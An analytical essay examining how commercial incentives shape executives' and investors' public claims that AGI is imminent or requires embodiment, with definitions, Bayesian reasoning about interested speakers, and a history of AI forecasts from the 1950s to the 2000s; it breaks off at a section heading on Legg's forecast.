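# How commercial incentives shape public claims about imminent AGI and embodied AI

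## What is being claimed, and who earns from it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Executives of companies that build AI models, chips or robots often tell the public that AGI has arrived or will arrive within a few years (an imminence claim). Some also say that AI must have a body, or data from bodies, to become generally intelligent (an embodiment claim). Their companies do better when investors, customers and governments believe them. Critics argue that executives say these things because the market rewards such claims, whatever the evidence. This argument is the demand-driven critique. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the pursuit of AGI has steered trillions of dollars in investment.

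### Two statements and what the speakers sell

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-6 Astra model. Greg Brockman, its president and co-founder, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman said he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Horne (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* that the company does not officially call Astra AGI. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that no contract depends on the term any more and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

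OpenAI sells access to Astra. A limited set of organisations got it first, with paying ChatGPT subscribers, businesses and outside developers to follow within days. Developers pay from $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and OpenAI promises them "more useful work for every dollar". Brockman said the AGI era could be considered to start with "computer use", the model's ability to operate a computer as a person would, and told reporters that this ability was a particularly important part of what was new (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). The launch materials also advertise Astra as "the world's best computer use model" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). OpenAI was therefore selling the same feature it presented as evidence of AGI, as one would expect whether it was using AGI as a slogan or had built something close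 to AGI and wanted to sell it.

The second statement is from Bernt Børnich, founder and chief executive of 1X Technologies, which is developing a home robot called NEO. Børnich said on a podcast run by the chip maker NVIDIA that for robots to be truly intelligent, "they have to live and learn among us". 1X plans to put NEO into homes and use the robots' experience there to improve them, which Contrary Research describes as a "data flywheel". If Børnich is right, a company needs to put robots in homes before it can make them truly intelligent, and households that take a NEO supply training data as well as revenue. Børnich was talking about robots and how they should behave around a pet or an elderly person, but others extend the idea to all AI. *Data Will Get Us to AGI*, a report from the research firm Delphi Digital, calls robotics "the critical missing ingredient for true AGI".

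### What counts as AGI

Brockman's statement is hard to check because people use the term "AGI" in several ways. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The OpenAI Mission*, a 2019 post by Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used nearly the same words. The post was about a new legal structure that would help the company "raise more capital". The wording has varied. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work, and Forlini recalls the old definition as covering *all* economically valuable work, a far higher bar than most of it.

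Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In March 2025 he expected AI to match humans at any task within five to ten years, according to a CNBC report cited by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the industry. A third kind of definition is purely economic. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in early 2025 that "the real benchmark is: the world growing at 10 percent", and a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly set the threshold at $100 billion in profits.

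How well Astra does depends on which of these definitions one picks. Its scores on reasoning tests are close to perfect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in situations the model has not met before. (Forlini gives 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, against 7.8% for OpenAI's previous best model.) But Hassabis's definition requires the full range of abilities, so a system that lacks even one does not meet it. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed the term AGI before companies took it up, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, holds that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first.

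The charter definition is easier to meet, since a system can be poor at some jobs and still beat people at most of them. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks, OpenAI reports that the model scores 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier model. That is fast progress, but the model still fails more than a quarter of the test. A model on a server also cannot lay bricks or bathe a patient, so whether it meets the definition depends partly on how much physical work one counts. Astra clearly fails Nadella's test, because the world economy grows at around 3% a year.

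Astra easily meets another definition of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. This standard separates generality from skill, so a pocket calculator counts as superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models count as general but not very good. Conversely, a narrow system for placing advertisements could in principle earn $100 billion and pass a profit-based test of AGI while understanding almost nothing.

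Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI "primarily suit the economic arrangements" of the people trying to build it. OpenAI's history gives them some support, since a definition in terms of valuable work is a natural one to put before investors. Although Microsoft sells AI, Nadella set a bar for AGI that its products plainly miss. A high bar also suited Microsoft, which at the time stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. I take from this only that one cannot guess a speaker's interest from their industry.

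Superintelligence is a stronger term than AGI and means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence.

### What counts as embodied AI

Embodied AI, which companies often call "physical AI", is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot or other body. The body can be a humanoid robot, which is shaped roughly like a person, or something else, such as a self-driving car.

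*Embodied AI* (Tellez, 2026) contrasts the current use of the term with an older, stricter one. About 35 years ago, some researchers began to argue that intelligence can only develop through a continuous loop between a program, a body and its surroundings. Today people use the term for any AI program that runs on a robot, including a language model trained on web text and then connected to a speaker and a camera. Tellez writes that such a machine does not qualify in the strict sense, and that nobody yet knows how to build the equivalent of a language model from a robot's own experience. The ambiguity is commercially useful because a company can sell a robot that is embodied in the loose sense and cite the strict theory to explain why its product will lead to general intelligence. Tellez, whose company teaches robotics, calls the loose usage largely marketing and admits that he may eventually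 have to adopt it for business reasons.

### Who earns when people believe

Model developers have the most direct interest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast interview in the summer of 2026 that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's model at the time was near the threshold, according to 龙's report on a Chinese financial news site, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. He conceded that he was perhaps too confident about future models. He also said that OpenAI really wants to sell AI, and that modest profits on several trillion dollars of revenue would cover the cost of training. Revenue on that scale makes sense only if AI does a large share of the world's work, so for Altman the forecast is close to being the business plan. A developer can also raise money on the forecast alone. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. By March 2025 the company, which had no product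 on the market, was worth $30 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal headline that the AI Now Institute cites.

Chip makers and cloud companies earn indirectly from claims about AGI. OpenAI trained Astra at a single site in Texas on more than 100,000 GPUs, the type of processor Nvidia is best known for. Altman recalled that when OpenAI first asked suppliers for computing power on this scale, nearly all of them said it was crazy, but Microsoft then agreed and Oracle later became an important partner. Amazon's cloud service also offers Astra to customers. Suppliers earn money when developers build as though AGI were coming, and they receive much of it before anyone knows whether AGI will arrive.

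Robot makers also make claims about AGI. Elon Musk wrote that Tesla would "probably" be the first to make AGI "in humanoid/atom-shaping form", according to PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Says Tesla's Robots Could One Day Reach AGI-Level Intelligence*. At the time, Tesla was preparing the first version of its Optimus robot meant for large-scale manufacturing.

Investors make such claims too, often to audiences that include governments. Masayoshi Son, the chief executive of the investment group SoftBank, said "AGI is coming very, very soon" in January 2025, at the press conference where Donald Trump announced Stargate, a programme of AI data centres. In robotics, the venture capitalist Modar Alaoui told Fortune (2025) that many researchers now believe humanoids or some other physical form of AI will "become the norm". Alaoui founded the Humanoids Summit, which drew more than 2,000 people to California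 in December 2025. By then, Fortune reported, the consultancy McKinsey had counted about 50 companies that had each raised at least $100 million to develop humanoids. Together, they had raised at least $5 billion or so, and probably much more, since McKinsey's count included only companies that had reached $100 million.

Founders pursuing rival approaches need investors to believe that the leading approach will stall. Koetsier reports in *1X Launches Humanoid Robot World Model Lab* that Børnich said at the launch of the new 1X laboratory that you cannot fine-tune your way to AGI. Fine-tuning means adjusting a finished model with extra data, and Børnich argues that competitors treat robot data this way, as an afterthought. 1X set up the laboratory to train world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings change, on video and robot data from the start. The technical argument may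 be sound, but it also gives investors a reason to fund 1X.

### Who earns when people doubt

Sceptics have interests too. Hanna and Bender published a book, *The AI Con*, a few weeks before their essay. Goertzel works at the SingularityNET Foundation, which pursues its own route to AGI, so his project benefits if Astra lacks a creative spark. Even Agüera y Arcas's view that AGI arrived years ago is convenient for someone at Google, because it makes OpenAI's announcement old news.

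Cosima du Pasquier told Fortune at the Humanoids Summit that robotics "has a very, very big hill to climb", and she has a clear commercial interest in that claim. A week earlier she had incorporated Haptica Robotics, which works on giving robots a sense of touch, and she said that her first customers were the people in the room. But Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the Roomba maker iRobot, describes the same problem. He says, as Fortune (2026) reported, that today's humanoids will not learn dexterity despite the hundreds of millions or perhaps billions of dollars going into their training, partly because nobody has a store of touch data like those for speech and images. Because Brooks and du Pasquier have different businesses, their agreement is some reason to think the problem is real.

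Royalties from a critical book are tiny next to a $30 billion valuation. The incentives for individuals may not be as unequal, because a writer known for one position can lose most of their reputation by giving it up.

### Three questions to keep apart

A speaker's financial interest is the easiest thing to establish, using prices, shareholdings and contracts. It is much harder to establish whether that interest shaped the statement, because that requires some idea of what the same person would have said without the money. The best evidence comes from comparing the statement with the speaker's earlier statements, statements made under legal liability, and statements by similar people with nothing to gain. Whether the statement is true is a separate question that only evidence about AI can settle.

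Arguments about AGI often shift from one of these to another. The AI Now Institute finds the definitions and dates too unclear to argue over and calls it "more urgent" to ask whom the focus on AGI serves. That is a reasonable priority for a policy group, but knowing who benefits doesn't establish how near AGI is. The word "hype" can lead to the same shift. Hype is promotion that raises expectations above what the evidence supports, so calling a statement hype requires looking at the evidence, not just the speaker's shares. Brockman had an obvious interest on September 3, but we don't know how much it influenced him. What he said is true under Agüera y Arcas's definition and false under Nadella's.

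A commercial interest does not always make a claim more optimistic. In August 2026 shares in the Chinese robot maker Unitree rose 460% after the company went public. That same week its chief executive, Wang Xingxing, said that humanoid robots were still years from their "ChatGPT moment", the point at which a technology suddenly reaches a mass public, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026). Altman, whose company earns its money mainly from software, had put the same moment two to three years away. The two forecasts may be compatible, since two to three years are also "years", but Wang's sounds more cautious, even though he was the one with robots to sell.

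## How can a commercial interest change what is said without anyone lying?

Wang's caution is surprising because a company usually gains more from predicting that AGI is near than from predicting that it is distant. Investors pay less for money that arrives later, since they could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime and distant plans often fail. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI will one day pay its owners $10 trillion and that investors discount future money at 15% a year. A payoff 5 years away is worth $10 trillion ÷ 1.15⁵ today, or about $5.0 trillion, while one 20 years away is worth about $0.6 trillion, an eighth as much. At a discount rate of 8%, the near payoff would be worth only about three times as much as the distant one.

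Executives do not have to fully convince investors that the payoff is near. At a 15% annual discount rate, an investor who sees a one-in-eight chance of the payoff in 5 years, and no chance of it otherwise, should pay about as much as one who is certain of it in 20 years. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that hype presses people to act before an opportunity vanishes. The drawback of a near date is that the public can check it sooner, but by then the company may have raised its money.

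### Five routes from an interest to a statement

This difference in value can change what the public hears in at least five ways, and only one of them involves a lie.

Selection can change which forecasts the public hears without changing anyone's mind. If ten founders honestly expect AGI in anywhere from 3 to 30 years, investors who find them equally credible will pay most for the companies with the earliest dates. Those companies then hire, and a researcher who thinks AGI is decades away is less likely to apply. Journalists quote the heads of the largest companies, so the public hears mostly early dates, even though all ten founders said what they thought. People know about Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, but not about founders whom investors turned down for being too patient.

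Selection affects the sceptics too. The forum post *AGI Hype* recommends academics as more level-headed than the industry. It cites a 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But researchers who expected scaling to work had a strong reason to leave for the companies that own the computers. Those who stayed in universities are therefore probably more doubtful than the field as a whole, even if nobody in either place is biased.

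Motivated reasoning does change minds. People who want a conclusion look harder for flaws in the evidence against it than in the evidence for it, and they sincerely believe the result. Forecasts of AGI leave a lot of room for this because they combine many judgements that nobody can check quickly. Suppose that AGI within ten years requires five independent things to go right. Someone who gives each of them a 70% chance arrives at 17% overall, while someone who gives each 80% arrives at 33%. A lean that is hard to notice at any one step has doubled the forecast. (Economists have measured a favourable lean among financial analysts whose employers do business with the companies they rate.)

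In an interview released in March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whether money, power and fame make it harder to admit to himself that he is wrong. According to Lockwood's notes on the interview, Huang said no, explaining that he does so much of his work publicly that almost everyone sees his mistakes. That is a good answer about chips, which can be tested, but it is less reassuring about AGI, where claims may take years to be proved wrong, if they can be proved wrong at all.

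Emphasis can mislead an audience even when every sentence is sincere. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from late 2024, one by Altman and one by Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Both men sincerely acknowledge risks, but within a story in which AGI is bound to arrive and life becomes far better. A reader may therefore come away thinking of the risks as minor. Barkett's close reading of the essays can't establish whether readers actually do.

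Sometimes the audience adds the emphasis. Huang told Fridman "I think we've achieved AGI", which made headlines. Later in the same interview, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, concludes that Huang knew both that AI still falls short of people and that his first remark would cause a frenzy. The interview supports the claim that he knew AI's limits, but the claim that he foresaw the frenzy is a guess about what he was thinking.

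The same remark shows how a claim can depend on a convenient definition. Fridman had proposed his own test for AGI, which was whether an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion, and asked if that was five to twenty years away. Huang said it was possible now, and pointed out that Fridman had not said the company must keep its value "forever". On this reading, an app that was popular for only a few months would be enough. As Kahn notes, few AI researchers accept this definition. Days earlier, Google DeepMind researchers including Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term AGI, had proposed a much harder test. A system would have to match the median adult in each of ten faculties, such as memory, learning and social cognition, and the models of the time did not. The same models were therefore AGI by one definition and not by the other, though in Huang's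 defence, Fridman had chosen the easier one.

Huang had also said in 2024 that the date depends on the definition. Business Day (2024) reported his guess that AI would do well on every human test within five years. He was answering different questions when he said "five years" in 2024 and "now" in 2026, so the two answers don't show that his forecast sped up.

A company can use several definitions of AGI at once. In March 2023 Microsoft researchers published a paper arguing that OpenAI's GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete form of AGI. By Kahn's account, Microsoft and OpenAI added the $100 billion profit threshold for AGI to their contract that same year, and GPT-4 was nowhere near meeting it. By February 2025 Nadella was dismissing self-declared AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", The Decoder reported. Kahn thinks Microsoft ignored the contract's definition when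 that suited its marketing. But the researchers may simply have been impressed by GPT-4, and nothing obliged them to use the contract's definition.

In deliberate deception, by contrast, the speaker knows the statement is false. In April 2025 the US Department of Justice announced fraud charges against Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. Saniger allegedly raised over $40 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases on its own, when workers in the Philippines were completing them. Prosecutors say he knew the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and hid it, GMA News reported. Nisli (2026) explains that start-ups are tempted to exaggerate what their AI can do because the more they exaggerate, the higher their valuation climbs.

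A lie about what a product does today is easier to prove than a lie about when AGI will arrive, because only the first can be checked against company records. But forecasts can still lead to charges. In August 2026 the US markets regulator, the SEC (2026), filed settled charges against the start-up GenesisAI and its founder over alleged misrepresentations that included projected revenue. They had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors.

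### Telling the routes apart

Each route would leave different evidence.

| Route | What the speaker believes | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | What they would have believed anyway | They held the view before they had the job or the money, and people who got neither held other views |
| Motivated reasoning | The convenient conclusion | Their view moved after they acquired the interest, while people with the same evidence and no interest did not move |
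| Emphasis | More than they stress | The full interview or technical report contains caveats that the speech or headline lacks |
| Convenient definition | The claim, in one sense of the word | The claim fails under a definition the speaker used earlier, or the definition changes when a product or contract does |
| Deliberate deception | Something else | Internal messages or data contradict the public statement |

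Outsiders rarely see a company's internal messages, so for most statements about AGI they can analyse the company's incentives but can't present evidence about its intentions. *AGI Hype* makes this claim about the industry in general, which goes too far, since prosecutors present evidence about intentions in fraud cases.

How people use their own money can help distinguish motivated reasoning from deception. A founder who keeps all their shares when they could sell at a high price probably believes their own forecast. Economists call this a costly signal, an act that would be too expensive for someone who did not believe what they were saying. It is evidence only of sincerity, so it does not rule out motivated reasoning, because people who deceive themselves also believe what they say.

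### How far to discount an interested speaker

A listener often can't tell which route is at work, but still has to decide how much the statement is worth. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive within five years, and an executive then announces that it will. She needs two estimates: how likely he would be to announce this if it were true, and how likely if it were false. His company needs customers either way, so she might choose 0.95 and 0.80. By Bayes' rule, her new belief is

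(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.285 ÷ 0.845 ≈ 34%.

The announcement has barely changed her estimate. Now suppose the speaker is a researcher with less at stake, who would make the claim with probability 0.70 if it were true and 0.20 if it were false. The same calculation gives 0.21 ÷ 0.35, or 60%. These inputs are illustrative, and people who disagree about AGI will also disagree about them.

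How much the claim should change the listener's estimate depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is about 1.2 for the executive and 3.5 for the researcher. As long as the ratio is above 1, the claim can't lower her estimate below the original 30%. "He would say that anyway" is therefore a reason to ignore an executive, but not to believe the opposite.

Knowledge can partly offset a commercial interest. An executive who has seen unreleased models may have much better evidence than an outside researcher. If that evidence makes him say AGI is near with probability 0.90 when it is and only 0.30 when it isn't, his claim raises her belief to 56%, almost as far as the researcher's did. Defenders of the companies' forecasts are in effect arguing for numbers like these, while critics are arguing for numbers like the first pair.

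The calculation also shows why an interested speaker's silence is worth noticing. If the first executive declines to say that AGI is near, the listener should lower her estimate from 30% to about 10%, because he would nearly always have said it if it were true. The researcher's silence would lower it only to about 14%. By the same logic, Wang's caution about humanoids is more informative than his enthusiasm would have been.

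Listeners can easily overestimate how much evidence repeated claims provide. Ten executives like the first one would together raise the listener's belief from 30% to about 70% if each judged independently. But if they share the same incentive and have read the same benchmark results, the tenth adds almost nothing to the first. Journalists also make the problem worse by selecting the boldest opinions. When hundreds of people hold honest and varied views, somebody will say that AGI is near whether or not it is. The listener then learns little from the claim, even if the speaker has no commercial interest in it.

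### Promises that help to make themselves true

Unlike weather forecasts, forecasts about technology, including AGI, affect what they predict, and sociologists of expectations study how. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, propose looking *at* the future rather than *into* it. They examine what people use a prediction for now, such as raising money and coordinating work, and set aside whether it is right.

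*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is the usual reference for the field. Barkett summarises it as arguing that promising a technology attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. Harro van Lente, a co-author, had worked on the idea since the early 1990s. *Promises, promises, promises* (Nerlich, 2017) quotes van Lente and colleagues as saying that expectations attract "necessary allies" and build "mutually binding obligations and agendas".

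*Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes a cycle that starts with a vague promise. Supporters turn the promise into specific requirements, and funders pay for a project to meet them, which gives researchers a protected space to work in. The results lead to a more precise promise, and the cycle repeats. The gap between promise and reality may narrow with each round, but it doesn't always.

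An executive could exaggerate how near AGI is and still turn out to be right because investors believed him. OpenAI's history fits this pattern. Other suppliers thought its request for computing power was crazy, but Microsoft agreed to it, and OpenAI later pointed to Astra's abilities as a sign that the AGI era had begun.

The same process makes a promise hard to withdraw. Once a partner has built data centres and employees have accepted shares as part of their pay, an executive who pushes the date back by ten years lets all of them down. Someone who made a forecast sincerely may keep repeating it after starting to doubt it. Emphasis or motivated reasoning can then replace honest belief, and even the speaker may find it hard to say when that happened.

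Promises about a technology also attract people who did not make them. Borup and Konrad found that "nanotechnology" served as an umbrella term for work already under way in physics, chemistry and biochemistry. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) sees the same relabelling today, as researchers and companies claim they were doing the fashionable thing all along. He remembers a trouser maker advertising its nanotechnology on television.

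Commercial enthusiasm can't make a technology work, however. Brown and Michael studied hopes of transplanting animal organs into people, which ran into tissue rejection and the risk of diseases jumping between species. Borup and Konrad describe cycles in which expectations build up and then collapse, sometimes several times in the same field. Brooks gives the example of Hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through tubes at very high speed. Every company founded to commercialise it has shut down.

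An economist might say that commercial incentives are enough to explain this language, because talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation and talk of helping humanity keeps regulators friendly. Barkett accepts this account but calls it incomplete. He argues that Altman and Amodei also use their essays to establish their right to speak about humanity's future, and that their companies' interests then depend on that role. This is plausible, but two essays are little evidence for it, and Barkett concedes that imitation or shared market pressure may explain part of the resemblance between them.

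### Brooks on chatbots and humanoids

Brooks (2025), in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, argues that hype has grown in much the same way around both technologies. Generative AI, which produces text and images, is promoted as cheap office labour, and humanoids as cheap manual labour. Brooks does not sort his observations by route, but all five routes appear in them or are closely related to them.

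The clearest way is by selecting who does the research. Start-ups in generative AI and humanoid robotics have reached valuations in the billions before shipping a product, some at the seed stage, the earliest round of funding. Universities can't afford to compete in either field, because generative AI takes huge amounts of rented computing and humanoid developers pay people to demonstrate manual tasks for thousands of hours. The people who can run the most important experiments therefore tend to work for companies with something to sell.

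Brooks thinks the beliefs begin with an ordinary mistake. A person who writes fluently can usually also reason and knows many facts, so people assume the same of a fluent chatbot. They likewise expect a robot with arms and legs to do whatever a person can. Academics, investors and founders then stake their papers, money and labour on these assumptions, which gives them a motive not to notice the mistake.

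Brooks describes two more errors that make humanoid robots seem closer. The first is expecting robots to get cheaper as fast as computers did. Engineers could halve the amount of current in a circuit about 22 times, a factor of roughly 4 million, because a circuit only has to detect whether current is flowing. A robot has to lift real objects, and Brooks guesses that its hardware could shrink by a factor of four at most. The second is expecting a laboratory demonstration to become a mass product within a year or two. Companies encourage this error through emphasis, since they choose which videos to publish. Brooks's September 2025 talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, was subtitled "Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient".

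The word "deployed" can also be conveniently vague, because it covers both a product with a few dozen satisfied customers and one in general use. Brooks first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's self-driving cars in 2012. By August 2026, he writes, Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. Brooks separates "delusional people who really believe things that they say" from promoters who "manipulate capital markets through their promises". He does not name anyone in either group or explain how to tell them apart.

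Parts of the comparison are weak. In 2025 Brooks wrote that language models can't reason and can only predict likely next words, which is hard to reconcile with Astra's results on FrontierMath. He also writes that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, but he supports this with the slow rise of the Unix and Linux operating systems and doesn't consider any program that spread quickly. Brooks also has an interest here, since he works in robotics and large companies have tried to poach his employees.

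A reader of the 2026 essay asked whether technologies now spread faster, so that AI might need ten years where the car needed fifty. Brooks replied that people always think this time is different because they like to feel that they live at a special moment. He was accusing them of motivated reasoning, which may well be true of some readers but does not answer the question about speed.

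## Were such claims made before there was money in them?

Researchers have predicted human-level machines since about 1950, sometimes in front of sponsors and sometimes when doing so damaged their own careers. This history provides a rough test of whether money is the main source of predictions that AGI is near. If it were, few people would have made them when nobody was paying.

### The perceptron

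In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and his sponsor, the US Office of Naval Research, presented the perceptron to reporters in Washington. The perceptron was an early neural network, made of simple units whose connections change as it processes examples. An IBM computer simulating one correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 cases. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

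Rosenblatt was bold in print too, but he included caveats. In the magazine of his employer, Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Rosenblatt (1958) announced the coming birth of a machine that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". He imagined perceptrons that would read handwriting, obey spoken commands and help to translate speech, but warned that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation and that practical uses were not close. A second version of the article appeared in the Office of Naval Research's *Naval Research Reviews* (1958). In the first version, the problem of how intelligence works is "about to yield" to theory. In the second, it "might soon yield", and the perceptron "now exists only in concept". The sponsor's readers therefore got the more cautious text, but it came out three months after the press event, and Rosenblatt may have been correcting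 the coverage.

The Navy also gained from the excitement. Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for the funding, later said that a government agency should publicise good work because this leads to "more support". Rosenblatt complained in 1962 that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

Rosenblatt's critics also had an interest in where funding went. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT favoured symbolic AI, which programs computers with explicit rules and competed with neural networks for military money. They spent years working out what perceptrons could not do and published their proofs in 1969. Papert later acknowledged that they were driven partly by seeing funding "dissipated" on neural networks. They were still right about the machines of their time. Their mathematics was sound, and the main neural-network projects had already run into trouble by the mid-1960s.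 But today's language models, which are neural networks, can read handwriting, follow spoken commands and translate, as Rosenblatt predicted.

### Simon's deadline and the Lighthill report

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of symbolic AI, made larger promises. In November 1957 Simon told a banquet of operations researchers, who use mathematics to improve how organisations run, that machines could already think, learn and create. Simon and Newell (1958) predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but none beat the champion in a match until 1997. In 1960 Simon predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines could replace people in every role in an organisation. RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) quotes his better-known version from 1965, that machines would do any work a man can do "within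 twenty years". The 1960 and 1965 forecasts both expired by 1985, so Simon at least did not push his deadline back as it came closer.

The US Air Force supported Simon and Newell's early work through the RAND Corporation, where they met. In the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) became the largest sponsor of AI. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the field had little to sell, so its health depended on persuading rich sponsors that "spectacular success was just around the corner". This is the demand-driven critique applied to the 1960s. But Haigh's own evidence partly weakens it. ARPA funded well-connected laboratories without formal competition and without asking for specific results, and Carnegie, Simon's university, was initially not among the main recipients. Simon probably did not need to predict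 a date to win a grant, although a reputation for bold ideas may have helped.

Researchers also had honest reasons to be too optimistic. Some expected to find out within a few years how people think, according to Open Philanthropy's (2016) review of early forecasts. Their programs also worked well on small problems, and it was not yet clear how badly they would do on large ones. A program that chooses among ten actions at each step has 100,000 possible plans of five steps but 10²⁰ plans of twenty steps. Computer scientists did not develop the theory explaining why so many AI problems grow like this until the 1970s.

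Sponsors had begun to lose patience by then. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a very critical report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council. According to Haigh, the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, so the most famous sceptic of the period was also writing for a sponsor that wanted a particular answer. Lighthill supported work on industrial automation and on the brain, and opposed only the ambition to unite them in a science of machine intelligence. That ambition was easy to attack because researchers had used narrow achievements to support vast promises.

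According to many accounts, Lighthill's report helped cause an "AI winter", a collapse of funding and confidence, from 1974 to 1980. Haigh doubts that the collapse was general. SIGART, the main American association for AI researchers, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, while sponsors were asking the elite laboratories harder questions. Membership cost little, so its growth doesn't measure how confident the members were, but interest in AI clearly did not depend only on large grants.

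In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized his own field in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, published in SIGART's newsletter. He complained of "wishful mnemonics", such as calling part of a program UNDERSTAND. A programmer who called it G0034 instead would have to demonstrate that it understood something. McDermott also thought the name of Simon and Newell's General Problem Solver had caused needless excitement. In his examples, such names mislead the programmers first, which can happen even when no investors are involved.

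### The boom of the 1980s

Private money arrived on a large scale with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The promise was that a company could capture its best employees' knowledge in software. Some systems did this in a narrow area. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one for years to check that the parts in customers' orders fitted together. But the programs failed on cases their rules did not cover, and the rules were expensive to update. The funding bubble burst in the late 1980s, which Haigh considers the real AI winter.

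Governments also paid for such promises. Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language. It spent roughly $400 million over ten years and got working prototypes, but no commercial success. The United States, partly out of fear of Japan, put $1 billion of public money into its Strategic Computing Initiative. The AI Now Institute calls this programme a failure even by its own standards and warns that progress depended then, as it does now, on scaling up computing power and data. The warning is weak, since scaling up computing power and data later produced ChatGPT. The episode is better evidence that governments will pay for a forecast when they fear that a rival believes it.

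### Forecasts from people with nothing to sell

Alan Turing had no product or investors when he proposed his "imitation game" in 1950, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one before 2000.

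Both men were too optimistic, so people can make this mistake without a financial incentive. But their forecasts were longer than Simon's, at 50 and 35 years compared with his 10 to 25. The difference is consistent with sponsors favouring near dates, but three people are far too few to establish that.

Turing and Good were respected scholars and risked little by speculating, but the risk grew after the disappointments that followed. Haigh writes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM) that the dream of human-like intelligence disappeared from AI textbooks when the early predictions became embarrassing. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook, for instance, gave the field's goals as making computers more useful and understanding the principles of intelligence. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought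 you were a nutcase".

In the comments under a December 2009 blog post, Shane Legg wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers because they feared "being labelled a crank". A survey of papers published that year would therefore have understated researchers' belief in AGI. Because Legg was writing at the time, his comment is better evidence than later recollections, which often exaggerate past hardship.

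The community did have some commercial interests, however. Goertzel had run an AI start-up called Webmind, which employed Legg for a time and collapsed in 2001. So dot-com investors could be persuaded to back such ideas, even if universities thought them eccentric.

Goertzel's circle also named the field AGI. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and security. According to *Shane Legg*, an online profile from Frontier Voices, Legg and Goertzel did not know this when they came up with the same phrase while looking for a title for Goertzel's book about general-purpose thinking machines. They needed a term to distinguish their goal from the narrow programs most AI researchers were then building. At that point, using the term was more likely to harm a career than to raise money.

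### Legg's forecast from 1999 to 2026

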